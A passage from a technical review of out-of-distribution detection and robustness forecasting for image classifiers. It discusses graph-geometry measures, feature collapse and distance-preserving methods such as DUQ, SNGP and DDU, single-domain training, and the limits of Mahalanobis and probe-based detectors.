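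Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Accuracy on the Line*, that ID accuracy correlated strongly with OOD accuracy across many architectures, training settings and kinds of shift that keep the classes the same. The correlation was weaker for some CIFAR-10 corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. When the classes stay the same, a geometric measure is therefore useful only if it adds predictive information beyond ID accuracy.

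### Graphs of each class

Hazratian and Zia report that geometry tracks accuracy on shifted pictures of familiar classes. They rescale each picture's feature vector to length 1 and build a graph for each class. Two pictures are linked if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and the link is stronger the closer they are.

Their first measure, the torsion proxy, describes how many alternative routes the graph contains. It is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of

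L = I − S^(−1/2) W S^(−1/2)

where W holds the strengths of the links and S is a diagonal matrix holding each picture's total link strength. If four pictures form a line with equal links, there is only one route between any two of them, and the torsion proxy is log 1.5, or 0.41. If they form a square, there are two routes, and it rises to log 2, or 0.69.

Hazratian and Zia interpret the measure in terms of the number of ways to connect all the pictures with as few links as possible. But in the graphs for which they give full measurements, the second-smallest eigenvalue is practically zero, which means each graph is in separate pieces. No set of links in these graphs connects all the pictures, so the interpretation applies only within each piece.

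Their second measure is Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of two linked pictures u and v:

curvature = 1 − (cost of moving u's neighbourhood onto v's) / (distance from u to v)

In a triangle with equal links, the neighbourhoods overlap and the curvature is 0.5. If u and v each have two other neighbours, with none shared and no links among them, the curvature is −0.67. Hazratian and Zia expect networks with lower torsion and higher curvature to be more robust, because small changes to a picture should then leave it among others of its class.

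Across checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the torsion proxy and 0.68 with curvature. Two simpler measures, the feature norm and anisotropy (how unevenly the features spread across directions), correlated with it slightly more strongly than torsion did, reaching 0.93.

### Was ID accuracy controlled for?

Hazratian and Zia neither compared their measures with ID accuracy nor controlled for it. This is a serious gap, because familiar accuracy, shifted accuracy and geometry can all change together as a network trains. A partial correlation would show how much geometry adds:

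r_gs·f = (r_gs − r_gf × r_fs) / √((1 − r_gf²)(1 − r_fs²))

A geometric measure's strong correlation with accuracy on shifted data could almost disappear after controlling for accuracy on familiar data. Suppose the torsion proxy correlates at −0.88 with shifted accuracy and −0.90 with familiar accuracy, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.95. The partial correlation between the proxy and shifted accuracy, controlling for familiar accuracy, is then only −0.18. The −0.90 and 0.95 are invented for illustration.

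Some of the other tests offer partial support. Shuffling the labels or features before building the graphs removed or reversed the correlations, so the measures depend on how each class is arranged. The correlations also grew stronger as the corruptions became more severe, whereas we might expect them to weaken if geometry merely reflected ID accuracy. But without the same measurements for ID accuracy, we can't tell whether geometry was the better predictor.

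The measures also gave mixed results as a way to choose a checkpoint:

| Chosen by | CIFAR shift: epoch | Accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet-C: epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True OOD accuracy | 199 | 89.8% | 40 | 33.0% |
| Torsion proxy | 199 | 89.8% | 20 | 32.5% |
| Curvature | 60 | 71.3% | 60 | 32.5% |
| Both measures | 160 | 86.3% | 60 | 32.5% |

The torsion proxy found the best checkpoint for the CIFAR shift, at epoch 199 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Judging by the number, this was probably the end of training, in which case using the final network would have worked equally well.

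A selection rule that uses only familiar data should give the same checkpoint whatever shift is tested later. The torsion proxy gave epoch 199 in one test and epoch 20 in the other, although Hazratian and Zia describe the checkpoints as the same. Some part of the setup must have differed, which makes the results hard to interpret.

Chou and colleagues compared fully trained networks with different settings, while Hazratian and Zia compared stages of training, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Geometry could indicate how far training has progressed without helping to choose between finished networks.

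### When unlabelled shifted pictures are available

Forecasting is easier with some pictures from the new conditions, even without labels. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, group such pictures by the classes that the network assigns to them. They then measure how far apart the groups are:

dispersion = log( Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) )

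Here m_j is the number of pictures in group j, μ_j is their average feature vector, μ is the average over all pictures, and k is the number of classes. With two groups of 50 pictures centred at 3 and −3 on a line, the score is log 900, or 6.8. If corruption moves the centres to 1 and −1, the score falls to log 100, or 4.6.

Three networks were each tested on CIFAR-10 test sets with 19 types of corruption at five severity levels. A linear fit to the score explained 97% of the variation in error on average, compared with 92% for average confidence. On corrupted TinyImageNet, the figures were 97% and 73%. On three collections of more natural shifts, the score explained 84% to 86%.

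These correlations are across test sets for one fixed network, so they don't show that the score can rank networks. Predicting an error rate from the score also requires some labelled shifted data to fit the line.

They also found that how tightly the images clustered around their group centres had almost no relation to error, although tightness within classes is central to neural collapse. The overall distance between the training and test features was unreliable too. Two corrupted test sets had almost equal distances, 223.4 and 224.0, but the network classified 61% of one correctly and 47% of the other.

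The dispersion score fails on adversarial images because they move features into the wrong groups and push the groups further apart, so the score rises as accuracy falls. Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect in adversarial digits, whose features were longer than normal. Xie and colleagues predicted accuracy much better when they used the true labels and normalised features instead, but the true labels would be unavailable in practice.

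### Why a correlation may not carry over

Even the usual link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift can reverse, depending on which networks researchers compare. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in random seed and retrained the final layer of each for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

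When Teney and colleagues plotted all the networks together but kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy disappeared. Those versions had similar ID accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy, so a study that sampled only them would have missed the trade-off. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations in four of five further datasets.

A feature that helps in one setting can mislead in another. If cows usually appear on grass in the training data and on sand later, relying on the background raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that higher familiar accuracy also goes with lower shifted accuracy when networks memorise wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features.

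Pooling networks from different families can also reverse the correlation between geometry and transfer. Suppose three networks from one family have dimensions of 4, 5 and 6 and probe accuracies of 60%, 62% and 64%. Three from another family have dimensions of 8, 9 and 10 and accuracies of 50%, 52% and 54%. The correlation between dimension and accuracy is 1 within each family, but −0.76 across all six networks.

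Controlling for other differences between models can help. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared 52 pre-trained models from 13 families. A measure of compression correlated with accuracy at −0.65, and at −0.71 after controlling for model size. But researchers can control only for differences they have measured, and details of how a model was trained are often unavailable.

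The ImageNet weights may already show such a limit. Chou and colleagues' geometric predictions were right in 80 of 99 comparisons among the convolutional networks, whose v1 and v2 weights come from different training recipes. The predictions were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons among the ViTs, whose versions differ in whether ImageNet training changed the pre-trained features.

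## What happens when training discards what sets unfamiliar inputs apart?

Every detector described so far works from a network's features, so it can use only the differences between pictures that those features preserve. Training teaches a classifier to separate its training classes and doesn't require it to keep other information. If an unfamiliar picture has the same features as a familiar one, no norm, angle or distance computed from those features can tell them apart.

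### Different inputs, same features

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) called this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. They illustrate it with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂, so its feature extractor might compute only h = x₁.

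The input (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data, but its feature is 1, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0). Any score computed from h therefore gives both inputs the same value, whether it is Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, softmax confidence or even the output of a probe trained on labelled examples of both kinds. If the unfamiliar inputs have extreme values of x₂ but the usual range of x₁, every such score has an AUROC of 0.5.

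Ignoring x₂ is sometimes reasonable. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, an extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. We can't tell from the training data which kind of variable x₂ is.

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with neural collapse, which concerns how tightly training pictures of the same class gather around their mean. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the two as closely related but distinct. In the example, h still varies a lot within each class and NC1 is about 0.29, so neural collapse is weak even though x₂ has disappeared. Conversely, a network could place every training picture exactly on its class mean and still send unfamiliar pictures elsewhere.

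### Making the network preserve distances

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed a detector called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It learns a centre for each class and treats an input as uncertain if its features are far from every centre. To discourage feature collapse, they add a penalty during training:

penalty = λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

K_c measures how close the input's features are to the centre of class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the sum of K_c over all classes changes with the input x, and the penalty keeps the gradient's length near 1. Penalising only large gradients didn't work as well, because a function that doesn't depend on its input has zero gradient and so isn't penalised.

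Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse is still mathematically possible, because the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient. For example, a function equal to x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), which has length 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores x₂.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, proposed a stricter condition for their method, SNGP. For any two inputs x and x′, they require

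L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit rules out collapse. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart, so their features would have to be at least 1,000 × L₁ apart. The upper limit stops small changes to the input from causing very large changes in the features.

SNGP is designed to meet this condition through spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. After each training step, spectral normalisation scales down any matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit.

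Limiting how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs preserves distances only in networks with residual connections, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and the limit ensures that their corrections differ by at most αd, with α below 1. The corrections can then cancel only part of the original difference, so the outputs x + g(x) are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. After n blocks, they are between (1 − α)ⁿd and (1 + α)ⁿd apart.

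The guarantee can be weak. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance of 1 could shrink to 0.001 or grow to 58. The guarantee also assumes that each block's input and output have the same size, but ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features. No continuous function can make such a reduction for all possible pictures without giving some different pictures the same features. Liu and colleagues note that a large reduction can still approximately preserve distances, but this could be true only for a limited set of pictures. Batch normalisation layers also rescale features, so *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends spectral normalisation to them.

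SNGP also replaces the final linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. Liu and colleagues tested each change separately in a Wide ResNet. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, another detection measure on which higher is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
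|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

Either change helped the networks trained on CIFAR-10. In those trained on CIFAR-100, neither helped much alone, but the combination did. This fits the theory, since preserving distances helps only if the final layer uses them.

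Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) simplified the approach in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to each class's features and rejects inputs whose features have low density under these Gaussians. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, DDU had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.911 for SNGP, 0.894 for softmax entropy (how evenly the softmax spreads its probability) and 0.859 for DUQ.

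Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and tested the networks on pictures of clothing. In LeNet and VGG-16, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped, which the team attributes to feature collapse. A ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated the two datasets better. But it also had residual connections, unlike the other two networks, so this comparison can't show whether spectral normalisation caused the improvement. The densities could also overlap because the Gaussians used to estimate them fit the features badly.

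### What later tests found

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these methods also help predict mistakes on familiar classes. They used corrupted CIFAR pictures and simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, in which the network labels every pixel. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one:

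| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Several networks combined | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | Training failed | Training failed |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU's density did worse than softmax entropy in every test, and slightly worse than guessing on the driving scenes. It may still detect unfamiliar inputs, a task on which Postels and colleagues found these methods competitive. A foggy street can be unlike the training data and still be easy to label. Mukhoti and colleagues use density only to measure unfamiliarity, and use softmax entropy to measure ambiguity.

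Stronger regularisation did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates, which challenges the theory more directly. In small networks tested on rotated digits, the correlation between regularisation strength and the quality of the estimates was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. The clearest positive relation, 0.76, came from a method that trains features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input. Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is using Euclidean distance to compare pictures. Moving a finely striped shirt slightly to one side can change most of its pixels without changing what the picture shows. However, these networks were fully connected and apparently lacked the residual connections that the distance guarantee needs.

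DUQ has also been hard to train on larger problems. Postels and colleagues attribute its failure on CIFAR-100 to unstable class centres. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the gradient penalty. Training succeeded after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning. Liu and colleagues, however, had trained DUQ on CIFAR-100 to 78.5% accuracy. Both DUQ and DDU are still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes them.

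Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining by taking features from an earlier layer, which may have lost less information. They choose the layer whose class means classify images most accurately, among those where variation within classes makes up more than 20% of the total. With this method, an ordinary VGG16 performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation.

### Training on one kind of picture

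Some training sets do especially little to teach a network the features that set unfamiliar inputs apart. If every picture is a microscope image of colon tissue, recognising that a picture is a microscope image doesn't help to distinguish tissue types. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, call this single-domain training and argue that it makes networks discard the information that identifies the domain.

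Their argument uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a tells us about b. It is zero if the two are independent. They assume that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the picture, z its features, y its label and β a positive constant. Features pay a cost for everything they retain about the picture and earn a reward only for what they reveal about the label. Yang and colleagues divide the picture into domain features x_d and class features x_y, and assume that the two are independent. Retaining x_d then adds to the cost without adding to the reward, so the best features satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0.

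Real training doesn't minimise this formula exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur. The mutual information also describes features only on the training data, so even a value of zero doesn't determine how they respond to other inputs. In the earlier two-variable example, suppose the feature is x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 10). It carries practically no information about x₂ during training, when x₂ almost never exceeds 4. But it maps (1, 1000) to 991, which any distance-based detector would reject.

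Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and yoga poses. They held out about a third of each dataset's classes to serve as unfamiliar pictures from the same domain. Pictures from other domains included digits, textures, everyday objects and chest X-rays. FPR95 here follows OpenOOD's definition, the share of *familiar* pictures wrongly rejected. These are results for ResNet-50, with averages that leave out the rock dataset:

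| Method | Average, same domain | Average, other domains | Colon, other domains | Kidney, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% | 76.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

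The 53.0% for colon tissue is an average over eight datasets, although the paper's abstract presents it as the result for handwritten digits. The figure for digits alone was 38.2%.

Complete collapse can't explain why softmax confidence did badly on pictures that people would reject at a glance, because Mahalanobis distance worked much better in the same networks. In the kidney-tissue network, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 3.8%, compared with 76.6% for softmax confidence, so the information needed to recognise other domains must have survived in that network.

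Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly. Good detection proves that features contain information about the domain, but poor detection may only mean that the detector fails to use that information.

Their remedy is a filter that uses DINOv2, which was trained on a wide variety of pictures. It rejects any picture whose DINOv2 features are too far from those of the training pictures and passes the rest to an ordinary detector. The filter almost solved the problem of detecting pictures from other domains, but it did not help detect new classes within the same domain. It also worked poorly for rocks, where nearest-neighbour distance still had an FPR95 of 52.5% after filtering, because outliers in the training data, such as a photograph of a marble countertop, had made the filter too lenient.

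### Teaching a network to retain more

The filter requires running a second network on every picture. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses DINOv2 during training to make the classifier retain more information. It also replaces the claim that information is lost completely with a more measurable one, that training *suppresses* the directions in which other domains would stand out.

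For example, a feature of the form (x₁, 0.001x₂) maps (1, 1000) to (1, 1). This is only 1 away from the features of (1, 0), so the input looks ordinary by Euclidean distance. But training features have a standard deviation of only 0.001 along the second axis, so by Mahalanobis distance the input is 1,000 standard deviations away. Detectors often add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits this effect. Adding 0.1 would reduce the distance from 1,000 standard deviations to about 3.

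To measure suppression, Yang and colleagues split the total covariance of the features into its between-class and within-class parts. If training removes nearly all the within-class variation, the features of C classes barely vary outside the C − 1 directions that their means can span. They also compute the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

where p_j is the share of the total variance along direction j. Four equal variances give an effective rank of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2. The table shows six of their eight datasets, with a ResNet-50 that has 2,048 features:

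| Training data | Classes | Variance within classes | Effective rank, ordinary training | Effective rank, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 0.9% | 5.2 | 12.1 |
| Food | 67 | 2.0% | 65.3 | 117.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 7.2% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 65.1% | 4.5 | 47.0 |
| Garbage | 6 | 77.2% | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Rocks | 5 | 89.5% | 307.9 | 389.3 |

In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank of the features after ordinary training was close to the number of classes. But low rank didn't reliably coincide with poor detection. In the similar ResNet-50s from the 2025 paper, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 3.8% for kidney tissue and 44.2% for rocks, although the rock features had by far the highest rank. The rock dataset has only about 1,250 training images, which may have contributed to its poor result.

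Yang and colleagues also prove that nearest-neighbour distances for familiar and unfamiliar pictures will be similar if both kinds look alike in the main directions and vary little outside them. These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion. In their own measurements, unfamiliar pictures usually had more of their feature length outside the main directions than familiar ones did, including in 28 of 30 tests on the six datasets with low rank. Even a small difference can be enough for detection if familiar features vary even less.

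The teacher-guided method starts from DINOv2's features for each training picture and removes the directions that separate the class means. What remains mostly describes differences within classes, such as style and lighting. During training, a small extra network has to predict the direction of this remainder from the classifier's features:

loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × (1 − cosine between prediction and remainder)

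The classifier's features must therefore keep information that training on the labels alone would not require. DINOv2 and the extra network are needed only during training.

These are average FPR95 figures on other domains, across the eight datasets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with teacher | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 13.9% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
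| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 38.9% |

Mahalanobis distance on the original DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 1.1%, so teaching closed a little under half of the gap between the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and the teacher. For new classes within the same domain, teaching lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 70.1% to 59.1%, which is still poor. Classification accuracy improved on five datasets but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses.

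The DINOv2 results are the best evidence that single-domain training harms detection of inputs from other domains. Fine-tuning on the single-domain datasets raised the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on other domains from 1.1% to 22.3%, although the architecture and starting weights were the same. But the same fine-tuning improved detection of new classes within the domain, lowering FPR95 from 81.2% to 68.3%.

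### Information that distances miss

A probe can help show whether information has vanished or a detector is failing to use it. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) probed 13 networks trained to classify skin lesions. The familiar images came from the ISIC 2018 dataset and the unfamiliar ones from PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs.

All the networks had been trained adversarially to make the two datasets hard to tell apart, and each had only 16 features. Eight detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, three versions of nearest-neighbour distance, ViM and the energy score, did worse than chance on these networks, with average AUROCs from 0.387 to 0.447. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.402 because the smartphone pictures tended to lie closer to the class means than the familiar pictures did. In one group of networks, the median squared distance was 8.6 for the smartphone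 pictures and 13.5 for the familiar ones.

Three kinds of probe, trained on the same features with examples from both datasets, had average AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.81. The adversarial training had therefore kept the detectors from picking up the difference but had not removed it from the features.

Distance from the class mean can fail to flag unfamiliar pictures even when the features partly separate them from familiar ones. In an idealised example, a class has 16 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In unfamiliar pictures, the first feature has a mean of 1 and every feature has a standard deviation of 0.9. The average squared distance from the class mean is 16 for familiar pictures but only about 14 for unfamiliar ones, because the smaller scatter across 16 directions outweighs the shift in one. Distance then has an AUROC of about 0.40, while the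 first feature alone has one of 0.77. A probe trained on labelled examples of both kinds can learn to use that feature, but familiar pictures alone give no basis for weighting it above the others.

Tran also found that a large change in geometry need not affect detection much. Another part of the training pushed the networks to separate information about the lesion from information about its context. Strengthening this pressure raised the ratio between the largest and smallest within-class variances from about 76 to 5,330, but the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance changed little, from 0.401 to 0.393.

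These networks are an extreme case because they were trained to hide the difference that the detectors were supposed to find. In one conventional ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, distance-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.828 on the same two datasets. That network differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of adversarial training. But a linear probe on its features reached 0.998, so even there the distance-based detectors failed to use much of the available information.

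## Is distance from the training features the right question?

Tran's probes found differences between familiar and unfamiliar pictures that none of the distances detected. Li and colleagues argue, in a 2025 position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that such failures are inherent in distance-based detection. A distance shows whether an input's features are unlike those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution.

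### What familiar data can't reveal

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with features h is out-of-distribution are

P(OOD | h) / P(ID | h) = [p(h | OOD) / p(h | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

Mahalanobis distance uses the training data to estimate p(h | ID), which describes how common features h are among familiar inputs. It does not estimate p(h | OOD), which describes how common they are among unfamiliar inputs and can't be estimated from any amount of familiar data.

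Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature that averages 0 in familiar inputs and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Anyone who knew this would reject high values and get an AUROC of 0.92. With only familiar data, we have no reason to treat 2 as more suspicious than −2, so we would use distance from 0, which has an AUROC of 0.86. If we add 99 independent features that don't differ between the two groups, the AUROC of distance falls to about 0.58, even though the useful feature alone still has an AUROC of 0.92.

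Few publications respond directly to this argument. Balachandran (2026) does so in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, mostly agreeing with it and proving a related result. If familiar and unfamiliar features have the same covariance and differ only in their means, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector with a single centre depends on the size of the shift but not on its direction.

Distance can still be the right measure if unfamiliar features are equally likely to land anywhere. In that case, p(h | OOD) is constant, and ranking inputs by p(h | ID) is the best possible strategy. Real unfamiliar features are not spread so evenly. In the network that Abrahao measured, they stayed mostly within the subspace that familiar features occupy.

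### Overlapping features and irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and in a plot of the two main directions in feature space, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs.

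To look for the same problem in larger networks, they tested a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two ViTs, all trained on ImageNet. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the features of in-distribution and OOD examples, then tested it on held-out examples. They treated the probe's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and called the shortfall from 1 irreducible error. On the harder datasets, even the probe couldn't clearly separate the two.

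Mahalanobis distance performed much worse than the probe, and Li and colleagues attribute much of that gap to irrelevant directions. They ran principal component analysis on the familiar and unfamiliar features together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average and closed nearly the whole gap in the ViTs. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, brought little or no improvement for the ViTs on ImageNet-OOD.

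The best directions also depended on the out-of-distribution dataset. In the smaller ViT, the 32 components chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

Some of the ten-point gain may be achievable without unfamiliar data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier often improved the plain distance by using principal component analysis to keep only the main directions of the training features, which aren't chosen for how well they separate the two groups. Li and colleagues also started from the plain distance without rescaling the features to length 1, which helps most networks.

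Another of their experiments shows that a model that describes familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. They started with the covariance fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As the fit to the ImageNet features worsened, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran found the same pattern in most of the networks he tested, with gains of up to 0.08 in AUROC, though a few did slightly better with the fitted covariance.

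### Is the probe really a ceiling?

A non-linear score can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when a linear probe can't. Suppose two familiar classes have features near −3 and 3 on a line, and unfamiliar features lie near 0. A linear score can only rank inputs by their position along the line, so its AUROC is 0.5. Distance to the nearest class mean is close to 0 for familiar inputs and close to 3 for unfamiliar ones, so it separates them almost perfectly.

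In practice this loophole seems small. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted both linear classifiers and small neural networks to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The two kinds of classifier performed about equally well.

Their results reveal a bigger problem with treating the probe as a ceiling. Lee and Kang tested each classifier on new pictures from an OOD dataset it had been fitted to, then fitted it again using only the *other* OOD datasets and repeated the test. These are the average AUROCs:

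| What was fitted | ImageNet, known dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, known dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Small network, all features | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

VarRatio compares an input's distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means, and uses no out-of-distribution data. On CIFAR-100, it beat the linear classifier by six percentage points on unseen datasets. The classifier had learned to recognise particular datasets, and much of what it learned was useless or harmful on others.

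Lee and Kang explain the drop geometrically. Let Δ be the shift from the average familiar feature to the average feature of the unseen dataset, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other datasets. The separation between familiar and unfamiliar scores, measured in standard deviations, then falls by

‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

For full feature vectors in the ImageNet networks, the shift had a typical length of 3.55 and the cosine was about 0.49. The separation therefore falls from 3.55 to 1.74, which should lower AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89. The measured AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917.

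Another comparison suggests that ignoring direction can help. Lee and Kang fitted one classifier to the distances from a picture to each class mean, listed in a fixed class order, and another to the same distances sorted by size. Only the fixed-order classifier could learn that a particular OOD dataset tends to lie near, say, the goldfish class. On ImageNet, the fixed-order classifier lost 8.3 percentage points when moved to an unseen dataset, while the sorted version lost 3.1. On CIFAR-100, the losses were 16.8 and 6.8 points.

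These results support Li and colleagues' finding that the best directions don't transfer. They also mean that a detector that must work on unknown inputs can't close most of the gap between it and the probe. On ImageNet, a score that wasn't fitted to any OOD data came within three percentage points of a linear classifier trained on four other OOD datasets.

The alternative of adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice.

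### Where distance still works

The failure on dogs doesn't imply failure on other inputs. Balachandran compared probes with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances in four networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the 18 far-OOD test sets, the better of the two distances had an AUROC between 0.75 and 1.00. The largest failure was with the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, where a probe had an AUROC of 0.953 and the better distance had 0.635.

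He had earlier reported that the gap between probes and detectors grows as unfamiliar data become more similar to the training data. He withdrew the claim because he had measured similarity with a detector's own score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

Another of his tests helps separate the effect of the distance chosen from the effect of feature quality. He took classes the networks *had* learned and treated them as unfamiliar, leaving their pictures out of the data used to fit the detector. The better distance then had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00 in all 20 cases. When he included those pictures, the range fell to 0.25–0.78, even though the features were identical. So distance can detect a missing class well if the network has learned to tell that class apart, which the three-class network had not been trained to do for dogs.

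Predicting how well a detector will work on a new network is still hard. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 ResNet-50s, the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in detection performance, beyond the separate effects of each.

### Separating confidence from the residual

One response to the problem of irrelevant directions is to look for a more useful direction within each class. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split a feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector w_c and a residual at right angles to it:

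residual = h − (h · w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c

For each class, CORE averages the residuals of the training pictures to find a typical direction. A new picture's membership score is the cosine between its residual and the typical direction for its predicted class. CORE standardises this score and the energy score using familiar data, then adds them.

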